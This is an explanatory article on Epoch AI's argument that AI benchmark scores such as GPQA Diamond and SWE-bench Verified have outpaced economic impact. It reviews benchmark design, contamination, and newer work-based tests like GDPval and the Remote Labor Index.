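# Epoch AI on why AI benchmark gains have not shown up as economic impact

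## The puzzle: high test scores and small economic effects

"The real reason AI benchmarks haven't reflected economic impacts" is a short essay from spring 2025 about why AI systems had barely changed the economy despite scoring very well on difficult tests. Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, co-wrote it. Epoch AI is a research institute that gathers data on AI and studies where the technology is heading. Its staff also build AI tests, which the essay criticizes.

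The essay appeared in *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI's weekly newsletter, which runs shorter and more opinionated pieces than the institute's formal reports. The posts give their authors' views, which Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse.

### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems and track their progress. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the system gets right.

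One of the best-known benchmarks is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A). David Rein and seven colleagues made it at the end of 2023 from 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote. "Google-proof" means that a clever outsider with a search engine should still fail. To check this, skilled people from other fields tried the questions. They spent over 30 minutes on average with unrestricted web access and got 34% right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). People who held or were working toward a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after setting aside clear mistakes they recognized afterward.

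GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the set, has 198 questions. A question got in only if both of the experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. Each question has four options, so a system that picks at random should score 25%, and low scores therefore overstate how much a system knows. If a system knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when GPQA came out, scored 39%, which by this formula amounts to knowing about 19% of the answers.

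Published figures for human expert accuracy on the Diamond questions vary. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65%, but that is the experts' score on all 448 questions. Gülen (2025), reporting on a later OpenAI model, uses a baseline of 70%. LabIndex, a reference site, gives 81.3% for the Diamond subset. This last figure is the most relevant, though it probably overstates expert accuracy slightly, since the subset favors questions that experts got right.

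By spring 2025 the best AI system had passed all of these figures. The testing firm Vals AI, whose results appear in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), measured 84.1% for OpenAI's o3, the highest score in its records for any model available at the time. Its results for models that were among the strongest of their day run as follows:

| Model | Release | Score on GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | November 2024 version | 53.8% |
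| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% |

The best score Artificial Analysis had recorded by October 2026 was 96.3%, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is about seven wrong answers out of 198 questions.

A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond is now saturated. Vals AI no longer runs it on new models, and Artificial Analysis lists it among the legacy evaluations in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. On Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, dates the saturation to the winter of 2025. Burnham considers two years a long life for a benchmark, since most last only months.

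The flattening at the top follows from how scores relate to ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relation with a simple formula:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the capability of the system and *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, both on the same scale. The slope α depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. The logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), traces an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A system whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α at 1, systems one, two, three and four units better score 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so equal steps in capability add 23, 15, 7 and then 3 points. Gains also shrink toward the bottom of the curve, so a benchmark that is far too hard gives weak and very weak systems nearly the same score.

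Real tests depart from this curve at both ends. Guessing raises the lowest scores, and errors in the questions can keep the highest scores below 100%. LabIndex cites an Epoch estimate that about 8% of the GPQA Diamond questions, or about 16, may be invalid. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores between 92.6% and 96.0% for six leading models. That range amounts to about seven questions, too few to rank the models' scientific ability with confidence.

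The rise in scores is nonetheless real. Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond itself and compares the results with what developers report, and for GPT-6 Astra the company's figure and the one from Artificial Analysis differ by only 0.3 points. The progress also wasn't limited to a single test. Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to put all the models on one scale. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 on that scale and o3 scores 2.51, and the best available models gained about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per model is a simplification. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The overall rise is still clear, and it is the first half of the puzzle.

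### The economy in spring 2025

The other half of the puzzle concerns money and work. In mid-2025 Epoch AI reported that the combined revenues of the leading AI companies had grown more than ninefold across 2023 and 2024, roughly tripling each year. That is very fast for any industry, but the growth started from a very low base, so AI revenue in spring 2025 was still small compared with the whole economy. To take invented numbers, an industry that starts at 0.01% of national output and grows ninefold still accounts for less than 0.1%.

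Revenue could understate the effect, since it measures only what customers pay. If a cheap subscription saved an office worker several hours a week, most of the benefit would go to the employer. If this happened widely enough, it would show up in employment figures or in productivity statistics, which measure output per hour of work. In spring 2025, neither showed much sign of AI.

Studies of individual workplaces had not settled the matter either. Even in November 2025, the blog post *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* described field experiments as "still very limited and with mixed results". The post did take the rapid rise in use as a sign that AI systems' abilities reached beyond the laboratory. People were evidently benefiting from the systems, but it was hard to tell how much.

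National statistics measure AI's economic effects imprecisely and can miss some of them. In August 2026, Ho and three co-authors estimated that official figures had understated US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they leave out most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. But that income comes from supplying AI hardware, not from using AI in offices and laboratories, so counting it would do little to resolve the essay's puzzle.

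The essay attributes this gap to the design of the tests. Researchers mostly did not build benchmarks to measure economic usefulness. They chose cheap and fairly simple tasks as stand-ins for real work, partly because few of them thought AI systems would soon be able to do that work. The systems then improved faster than they had expected and reached top scores on tests that were never meant to show whether a machine could do a job.

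### From a score to economic output

A high test score leads to economic output only if the test resembles work, the system does that work well enough for someone to use the result, and the work changes what firms produce. The essay is mainly about the first condition, but a failure of any of the three would produce the same mix of high scores and small economic effects.

GPQA Diamond resembles only a small part of a scientist's work. A working chemist spends little of the week choosing among four options to a question that somebody else has framed and whose answer is known. In the Epoch podcast, Ho says the logic breaks down somewhere in the common argument that a system that answers PhD-level questions can do PhD-level science. Burnham replies that models with high scores really are good at answering other questions of the same kind. That seems right, but the score doesn't show more than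 that.

The problem extends beyond GPQA. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) criticizes existing benchmarks because they "often consist of artificial rather than economically valuable tasks". It adds that designers often pick tasks because current models fail at them, which biases any comparison with people. Tests made this way are useful for spotting progress, but their tasks are a poor sample of the work people do for a living.

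Even tests based on real work may cover only a small part of it. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can fix bugs in existing software, and Epoch's 2025 study found it to be among the best tests of AI coding. But most of its tasks are small, clearly described bug fixes, and more than 80% of the tasks come from five software projects. A system could complete them all without being able to design a new product or work out what a customer wants.

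Some statistical evidence suggests that academic and work-like tests measure different things. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) applied factor analysis to benchmark scores, a method that looks for groups of tests on which the same models tend to do well. Each test receives a "loading" on each group's factor, which is near 1 if its scores follow the factor closely and near 0 if they hardly do. The analysis adjusts for date because newer models tend to be better at everything, which would otherwise make all the tests seem to move together. After this adjustment, GPQA Diamond loads at 0.95 on a factor for academic knowledge and at 0.01 on a factor for work-like tasks. GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, loads at 0.13 on the academic factor and at 0.84 on the work-like one.

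The division is less neat than those two tests suggest. AA-Omniscience measures factual recall but loads mainly on the work-like factor. The paper also includes a second kind of test, which measures how well benchmarks predict one another. According to its subtitle, the two kinds of test give conflicting results about economic benchmarks. A high GPQA score may therefore still carry some information about work, though it is a much weaker guide than its "PhD-level" label suggests.

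Even if a test matched the work closely, the system would still have to produce something people could use. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, Ho applies this standard to tasks from his own work and gives dated forecasts for them. One task is to rebuild the interactive web page for an economic model with over forty parameters. Ho counts a task as done only if he would want to use the result in practice, which is a stricter rule than most benchmarks have. A page with nine of its ten parts right might score 90% on a test that gives partial credit, but be of little use if nobody knows which part is wrong.

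How well AI systems perform depends heavily on how precisely the task is specified. In the podcast, Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch, gives the example of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a system must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The system has the documentation and can run the original program without limit, so it can always check what the correct behavior is. AI systems have rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines this way. Adamczewski guesses, with heavy caveats, that an engineer without AI would need several weeks. Few workplace tasks are specified that precisely. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* calls the resulting loss in performance a "messiness tax" and offers the hunch that it may be constant, meaning that systems would handle only some fixed fraction of the task length in real settings that they handle on benchmarks. If so, real-world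 ability would trail benchmark results but grow at the same rate. Whether the tax is in fact constant is an open question.

Finally, usable work does not automatically mean more output. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper that calls for new ways of evaluating AI, says that arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarks is that they cannot account for how people use AI or interpret and act on what it produces. A benchmark run ends when the system gives its answer, but in a firm somebody then has to read the answer, decide whether to trust it, and fit it in with everything else going on.

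The share of work that AI speeds up also limits the gain. If a team spends 20 of every 100 hours on writing, and an AI system makes the writing four times as fast, the writing takes 5 hours and the total falls to 85. Even if the writing took no time, the total would still be 80, because meetings, site visits and approvals would take as long as before. The 15 hours saved add to the firm's output only if the team finds something else worth doing with them.

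## How benchmarks came to measure something other than economic value

### What benchmark makers wanted to know

Most benchmark makers wanted to compare AI systems with one another, and a test can do that well without resembling anyone's job. Comparison requires tasks that some systems pass and others fail. A task that every system can already do doesn't help researchers compare them, however much employers would pay to have it done. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that benchmarks bring out differences in performance between models but don't show how the models' abilities would produce economic value. The paper presents this mismatch as a central reason why AI's economic impact is unclear, while noting that organizational and regulatory factors also matter.

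Other benchmark makers were concerned with safety. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents that coding test as part of the company's Preparedness Framework, its system for tracking dangerous abilities. A model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomy. For that purpose, OpenAI needed to know whether a model could fix code unaided, not whether a customer would pay for the fix.

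Benchmark developers often choose tasks that current systems fail, partly because they want a test to last. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives two examples: HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The developers of both tried candidate problems on the best models of the time and filtered the problems by the results.

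This kind of filtering makes later progress look larger than it is. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 candidate questions correctly, and the researchers keep only the 30 it got wrong. The model scores zero on the finished test. If its successor answers 85 of the original 100 correctly, including the same 70, it gets 15 of the 30 right and scores 50%. The benchmark score has risen by 50 percentage points, although performance on the full set of questions has risen by only 15.

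Cost narrows the choice of tasks further. Evaluators usually run GPQA Diamond between 8 and 32 times per model and average the results, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. At 32 runs that makes 6,336 answers to mark, which a computer can easily do by comparing letters with an answer key. Paying an expert to read 6,336 legal memos would be very expensive. But tasks that matter in the real world don't often have short answers that are simply right or wrong, as Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* acknowledges.

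### Where underestimated progress comes in

The Epoch essay suggests that benchmark makers may have deliberately chosen cheap stand-ins, partly because researchers underestimated how fast AI would improve. It gives the example of some researchers in 2016 who were working on autoregressive language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They tended not to think of AI systems as performing "economically useful tasks" because they thought the systems weren't capable enough.

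One online summary of the essay presents this underestimate as the main reason for the gap. The essay offers it tentatively, with the words "another part of the story may be", as a supplement to its more general point about what the tests were for.

Simple tests were reasonable stand-ins for real work while AI systems were weak. A system that could not answer short questions about a contract was very unlikely to be able to draft one, so a simple test was enough to rule out the harder task. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a system can do that task, because it may still be unable to find out what the client wants or notice that a clause is missing. The tests therefore became a worse guide to real work as systems improved and began to pass them.

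Low expectations of AI progress probably explain the design of older tests better than that of newer ones. Researchers created SWE-bench in October 2023 and OSWorld, a test of computer use, in April 2024. Companies were already selling AI systems as tools for work by then, and both tests use practical tasks. If these tests still do not measure a whole job, the need for cheap automatic grading seems a more likely cause than low expectations.

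Epoch's more recent explanation of the gap, in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), links to the essay and lists three features of benchmarks, but doesn't mention underestimated progress. Makers often calibrate benchmarks to compare the latest AI with earlier AI rather than with people, and often restrict them to tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train their systems to the benchmark, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching a high school student to the SAT. This last explanation is separate from poor design because it concerns what developers do with a benchmark after it exists.

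### SWE-bench Verified: real bugs, mostly small

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 public software projects written in Python. The AI system receives a project's code and a description of the problem, then writes a change to the code. Two sets of automatic tests check whether the change fixes the problem and whether code that worked before still works.

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that the benchmark's selection process favored small, isolated bugs. Its makers used only fixes that a project's maintainers had accepted and that included changes to the project's automated tests. Human reviewers then removed more than two-thirds of the samples because of unclear descriptions or unfair tests. These steps made the grading more reliable but removed much of the vagueness that engineers deal with at work.

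The reviewers also estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would need for each fix:

| Estimated time | Share of tasks | Average lines of code changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not reported |

The time estimates may be too low. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers try four of the problems in the shortest category, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four problems are too few to correct the whole table. The tasks also cover a narrow range of work, with 87% fixing bugs, 9% adding new features and 4% reorganizing existing code.

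Five projects dominate the benchmark, and one of them, the web framework Django, supplies nearly half of all the tasks. Half of the tasks date from 2020 or earlier. Most professional engineers work on private code that AI systems have never seen, so results on famous public projects may not carry over to their work.

Even within this narrow range, a passing patch may not be good enough to use. Automatic checks show whether code behaves as expected in the cases they cover, but a maintainer also has to understand the code and keep it working for years. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR paid four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review AI-written patches that had passed the automatic grading. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it adds it to the project's official code.) The maintainers would have rejected many of the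 patches. The three projects account for only 95 of the 500 problems, but METR found their pass rates representative.

This is good evidence for the design explanation, because maintainers would have rejected patches that the benchmark counted as successes. The benchmark still has some economic relevance. Brand and Denain consider saturation strong evidence that AI can fix small to medium problems in Python projects on its own, which would free engineers for system design and new features.

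On its *SWE-bench Verified* results page, Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". In early October, Stewart (2026) announced an Epoch initiative to audit benchmarks, and two weeks later Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported new results, both in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge another four.

### OSWorld: realistic tasks that take a few minutes

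OSWorld tests whether an AI system can use a computer. The system gets a virtual machine running Linux and a task, such as duplicating the last two slides of a presentation. A program checks whether the machine ends up in the right state, regardless of how the system got it there.

Epoch AI reviewed 361 of the benchmark's tasks. One researcher categorized every task and another checked a random sample. They found the tasks representative of what people do on computers. But the tasks are very short. The median task requires six actions, such as clicks and text entries, and only about 12% require more than 20. The benchmark's developers recorded a median human completion time of two minutes.

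The review also found that many tasks don't test what the benchmark appears to test. About 15% require only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In another 30%, a system can replace much of the intended pointing and clicking with commands and short Python programs. A model's score could rise because it got better at coding, even if it got no better at using menus and buttons.

How much this matters economically depends on the workplace. If an accountant wants the blank cells in a spreadsheet filled in, a short program works as well as a hundred clicks. But some companies rely on software that people can operate only through its windows and menus, and for them a high OSWorld score could be misleading.

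About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. Some lower scores, because a correct answer gets no credit if the answer key is wrong. These errors can't explain why scores were high while economic effects were small. Others raise scores. In one task, a spreadsheet is zoomed to 260% and the user asks to zoom out a little, but the grading program accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%.

Changes to the test also make progress harder to measure. OSWorld's makers revised most of the task instructions in July 2025 and have changed about another 10% since. Repairing a broken task can raise scores even if the models stay the same. Still, the best scores had risen from under 10% to almost 70% by the time of Epoch's review, and the reviewers attribute much of that rise to real improvement. A model at that level could do many two-minute office tasks but would still be far from able to run an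 office.

### Which occupations the tests cover

Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped 43 benchmarks for AI agents onto US occupations to see whether the tests as a group cover the work people do, something audits of single benchmarks can't show. They found that the tests concentrate on computing and mathematical work, which accounts for about 7.6% of US employment.

They also compared the benchmarks with lists of work activities and skills. According to *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of the study, no single benchmark covered half of all work activities. GDPval came closest, with 47.8% of activities and 58.5% of skills. Together, the benchmarks covered 85.4% of the 41 skill categories but only 56.5% of the activities.

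This supports the essay's view that benchmark makers weren't trying to measure the economy. It doesn't show that AI is bad at the untested activities. But the lack of tests may indirectly slow progress on them, if developers use benchmarks to decide what to improve and so put less effort into work that no benchmark covers.

### Training aimed at the tests

The main rival explanation is that the gap between benchmark scores and economic impact comes more from how companies train their systems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a November 2025 interview that training aimed at the tests raises scores more than it raises ability. Companies have a motive to train this way because they advertise new models with benchmark scores. On this view, even a well-designed test loses its value once developers start preparing for it.

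A model may be prepared for a benchmark because it saw the test questions or their answers during training, which researchers call contamination. Developers may also train it heavily on similar tasks, so that it becomes very good at that type of task without getting much better at anything else.

The problems and solutions in SWE-bench Verified are public, and Brand and Denain think it safe to assume that current models have trained on them. But that doesn't establish how much this contamination helped. They mention that on a related test, SWE-bench Multimodal, a model did better on problems from after its training data ended than on older ones. If it had succeeded mainly by remembering answers, it should have done worse on the newer problems. However, the sample was small, and the newer problems may have been easier to begin with.

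A model's score can also be raised by changing its scaffold, the software that connects it to the test and supplies its instructions and tools. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed SWE-bench Verified results by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. The model stays the same, so none of the difference comes from what it learned in training. Epoch warns that customizing the scaffold for each model risks optimizing for the test. Some of the gain may still be useful in practice, since commercial coding tools are scaffolds too.

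*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) examines how much contamination could distort measured progress. Using benchmark scores to adjust AI prices for model quality, Zhu estimated that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination hardly changed the ranking of models (an agreement of 0.998, where 1 means identical), but it shifted the estimated rate of price change by 0.49 log points a year, about two-thirds of the original estimate.

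Contaminated tests may therefore correctly identify the best model but mislead about how much better it is. The puzzle of high scores and small economic effects depends on the size of the improvement, so stable rankings don't refute Sutskever's argument. Zhu's result doesn't prove it either, because leaving out some benchmarks also changes which abilities the remaining ones measure, and that could explain part of the shift.

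### How to tell the explanations apart

More realistic tests should measure economic value better if the problem is how benchmarks are designed. But if the problem is that developers train models to score well on benchmarks, they will do the same for the new tests, which will then become worse measures of economic value too.

A useful first step would be to write new tasks of the same type and difficulty as the old ones and keep them secret. The gap between test scores and real work then splits into two parts:

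*P* − *W* = (*P* − *F*) + (*F* − *W*)

*P* is the score on the public test, *F* is the score on the fresh tasks, and *W* is the success rate on real work. Suppose a system scores 80% on the public test and succeeds at 40% of real tasks. If it scores 75% on the fresh tasks, familiarity with the public questions accounts for only 5 points of the 40-point gap. If it scores 50%, familiarity accounts for 30 points.

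On the Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham took the view that high-scoring models are also good at other questions of the same kind. If he is right, the first part is small, which would count against memorized answers as the main cause. Heavy practice on similar tasks could still be the cause, because it would raise the score on the fresh questions too.

The factor analysis in *One Capability or Many?* doesn't settle this either. All four of its economic benchmarks load most heavily on the work-like factor, as one would expect if academic tests measure a different ability. But format may explain part of the split, since the academic tests grade single answers while the economic ones grade longer tasks, tool use or human preferences. Developers may also have trained harder for one group than for the other.

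A better test would compare models that have the same score but received different amounts of training aimed at the benchmark. If the benchmark's design is the whole problem, they should do equally well at real work. If Sutskever is right, the model with more of this training should do worse. Outside researchers rarely know enough about a company's training methods to make this comparison directly, but they could look at changes over time. For example, METR could repeat its review with newer models that have similar SWE-bench scores. If maintainers accepted a smaller share of the passing patches each time, that would suggest that developers were increasingly training for the benchmark.

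## Tests built from paid work, and how AI does on them

If unrealistic tests were the whole problem, scores on realistic ones should track AI's economic effects. We can now check this, because several benchmarks built from paid work have appeared since the 2025 essay. OpenAI made GDPval, which covers office work in many occupations. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI made the Remote Labor Index from freelance projects. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to help train and test AI, made APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law.

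In February 2026, the best scores on the three tests were 74%, 4% and 30%, so someone judging how much paid work AI could do would have reached very different conclusions depending on the test they used.

### Where the tasks come from and who grades them

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the three benchmarks for Epoch AI. The main differences are these:

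| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Publicly available tasks | 220 | 10 | 480 |
| Origin | Experts wrote them | Past freelance projects | Experts wrote them |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Grader | Human experts | Human experts | An AI model with a rubric |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

For GDPval, OpenAI started from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP and picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers. Experts then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a possible client. The AI system gets the client's request and a price spreadsheet, and must look up the relevant World Health Organization standards online and produce an Excel file. Graders compare its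 file with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

GPT-5.2 Pro, the leader in February, won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%, which together make up the 74%. Graders preferred the professional's work in the other 26%, so the model won more than twice as often as it lost. But these comparisons don't show whether an employer could use either piece of work, or how bad the AI's work was when it lost. If some of that work contained costly mistakes, an employer would still have to check everything the AI produced.

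The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients paid for on the freelancing platform Upwork, at an average price of about $600. The index's developers paid freelancers an average of $41 for each old project. One project was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of the earbuds' features, and the freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it. Human graders judge, as a reasonable client would, whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. They must be able to see or hear the result, so the projects lean heavily toward design, video and audio.

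Bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote the tasks in APEX-Agents. A typical task comes with a folder of documents, many of them irrelevant. In one, the system must decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European privacy law, and the folder includes files about another client and about privacy laws outside Europe. An AI model then checks the answer against a list of facts. The developers revised tasks, partly with AI help, to make them harder for models. The easier parts of the job may therefore be missing, so a score of 30% doesn't mean that AI could do 30% of a junior lawyer's work.

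### How the scores changed during 2026

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%) acceptably. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for the same model, a difference of less than one project. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%.

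Better test conditions may explain part of this rise. In the first round, agents had only an hour per project and few of the programs they needed. The developers then lengthened the time limit considerably and installed more software, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%, so these changes alone don't explain the rise. The July models had even stronger scaffolds, but their scores ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%, which suggests that the choice of model mattered a great deal.

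By late September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led APEX-Agents with 75.5% (±4.7 points) on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 73.5%. Some of the rise from February's 30% may be due to changes in the test, since Mercor had moved to version 1.1 of the tasks by then. Some could also be due to training, since all 480 tasks are public and developers can train models on them. By contrast, 230 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects are private.

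GDPval was already the closest of the three to saturation in February. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which an AI judge compares the models' answers with one another. Claude Opus 4.6 did substantially better than GPT-5.2 on that version, so it might have scored above 74% on the official test. The Artificial Analysis version can't show how the models compare with people, because it leaves out the professionals' work.

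GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both count the share of tasks on which graders found the AI's work at least as good as a person's. The gap between 74% and 4% must therefore come mostly from the tasks and the conditions. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index take about four times as long as GDPval's tasks and require images, sound and 3D models, which AI systems handle less well than text. Limited tools made the projects harder still. For example, some of the agents used a Linux desktop, which doesn't run Photoshop, so they had to use a less capable program.

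A score of 4% fits the small economic effects of early 2026 much better than 74% does, which is some evidence that more realistic tests track the economy better. The evidence is limited, though, because multimedia freelancing is a small part of the economy, and weak results in animation can't explain why AI had changed so little in accounting or administration.

### Whether work-like tests measure a separate ability

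Tests like these are expensive, so they are worth running only if they reveal something that cheaper academic tests miss. The two kinds of test in *One Capability or Many?*, the statistical study from August 2026, give conflicting evidence on this.

They can disagree because they answer different questions. Factor analysis sorts tests into groups, while prediction depends on how closely two tests move together for any reason, including a connection between the groups themselves. If *r* is the correlation between the academic factor and the work-like factor, the study's loadings for the two tests imply this correlation between their scores:

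0.95 × 0.13 + 0.01 × 0.84 + *r*(0.95 × 0.84 + 0.01 × 0.13) ≈ 0.13 + 0.80*r*

If the factors were unrelated (*r* = 0), the correlation would be 0.13, and GPQA scores would be almost useless for predicting GDPval scores. If *r* were 0.7, the correlation would be about 0.69, and GPQA scores would account for nearly half of the variation in GDPval scores. The loadings would be equally clear-cut in both cases.

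Economic benchmarks can also predict one another poorly, even when they belong to the same group. Preparing a price quote and animating a pair of earbuds are both paid work, but a model may be much better at one than the other. The study has only four economic benchmarks, so one unusual benchmark could change the result a lot. The results suggest that work-like tests add some information, but they don't show that these tests measure one general ability to do a job.

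### What the tasks leave out

Brand and Burnham mainly criticize the tasks for being too self-contained. In all three benchmarks, the system gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result, whereas people at work ask what the client meant, show a draft and change course. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the system also receives only the files it needs, although finding the right files is often part of the job. APEX-Agents adds clutter, but Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how realistic that clutter is. None of the tests includes a company's policies or strategy, which an employee has to keep in mind.

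Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores wouldn't imply end-to-end automation of these professions. They expect a change more like the one coding agents have brought to programming, where people do less of the work themselves and spend more time planning, delegating and checking. They still expect AI with higher scores to be more useful, mainly as an assistant for separate tasks.

The criticism applies less to the Remote Labor Index. A freelancer who makes an animation for a stranger usually knows little about the client's business, so a self-contained brief is fairly realistic. A very high score on the index would come close to showing end-to-end automation, though only of a narrow kind of work. The one-shot format may also make AI look worse than it is, since a system that misreads the brief gets no feedback that would correct the mistake.

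A smaller problem with GDPval is that some tasks get easier as time passes. More than half of its tasks involve research, and the system may use the web. About 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025, which is easier to write once the figures are online.

### Ho's test on his own job

Ho tried a different method. In February 2026, in a newsletter post for Epoch AI, he chose three tasks from his own work and the work of his colleagues, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI agent to do it. He then forecast when AI would produce a usable result on its first try:

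| Task | Result | Chance of success by end of 2026 | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive web page for an economic model | A working page with wrong numbers and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but not worth repairing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website | Main text copied to Substack, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |

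Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, looked up the model's equations and quickly wrote a web page that ran and looked good at first. But many of the page's predictions differed greatly from the official version's, and it lacked the feature that lets users compare two scenarios. A visitor who didn't know the original might not have noticed either fault.

For the article, Claude Opus 4.5 had to summarize how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey's questions and offered explanations without evidence. Ho sent about forty comments over two rounds, which is feedback that the one-shot benchmarks leave out. Claude added the graphs and links, but new errors appeared, and Ho decided it would be easier to start again.

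The third task is dull work that usually takes Ho about two hours. Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy the text. After a restart, it began reading the document one screenshot at a time. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled post to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho connects this failure with METR's research on time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR found that horizons for work that requires looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in its main results. On that basis, a system that can handle five-hour programming tasks would manage clicking tasks of only three to seven and a half minutes.

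These are one person's judgments after short attempts, and Ho acknowledges that heavier users might get better results from the same systems. He also doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks. If AI learned to prepare good questions for Epoch's podcast, for instance, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks such bottlenecks can keep shifting for a surprisingly long time, so forecasts that reduce a job to one or two tasks tend to predict automation too early.

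### How far this revises the 2025 explanation

Ho uses GDPval to argue that careful design alone can't fix the problem with benchmarks. Hundreds of experts worked on it, and he estimates that just the time they spent doing the tasks cost around $700,000 (1,320 tasks at 7 hours each and $75 an hour). Yet models matched professionals on it soon after its release, while AI's economic effects stayed muted. Ho thinks this is because a benchmark has to be quick to run repeatedly, which restricts it to clean tasks with a definite end.

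The 2025 essay's points about the aims and low expectations of benchmark makers don't apply to GDPval. But its point about simple stand-ins for harder tasks looks stronger, because it applies even to GDPval, whose makers spent heavily on realism. The explanation for the gap between benchmark gains and economic impact therefore depends less on what researchers wanted to measure and more on what a repeatable test can measure.

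Ho attributes the cleanness of benchmark tasks to the need to run benchmarks automatically, but human experts grade GDPval, and they do so slowly. The need to compare models fairly is probably a bigger reason that its tasks are clean. To compare two systems, graders have to give both the same instructions and files and judge what each produces. A task in which the client changes his mind halfway through would go differently each time.

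The evidence from GDPval is also weaker than it looks, because Ho wrote in early February 2026, about two months after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Most firms need longer than that to reorganize their work around a new system, so small economic effects at that point don't show that GDPval overstated what the system could do.

### Epoch's own work as a test

Epoch later turned Ho's experiment into a regular evaluation, the Epoch Automation Reports. According to Mantell and Stewart, the October 2026 round gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research project design, and research on AI data centers. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, along with about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

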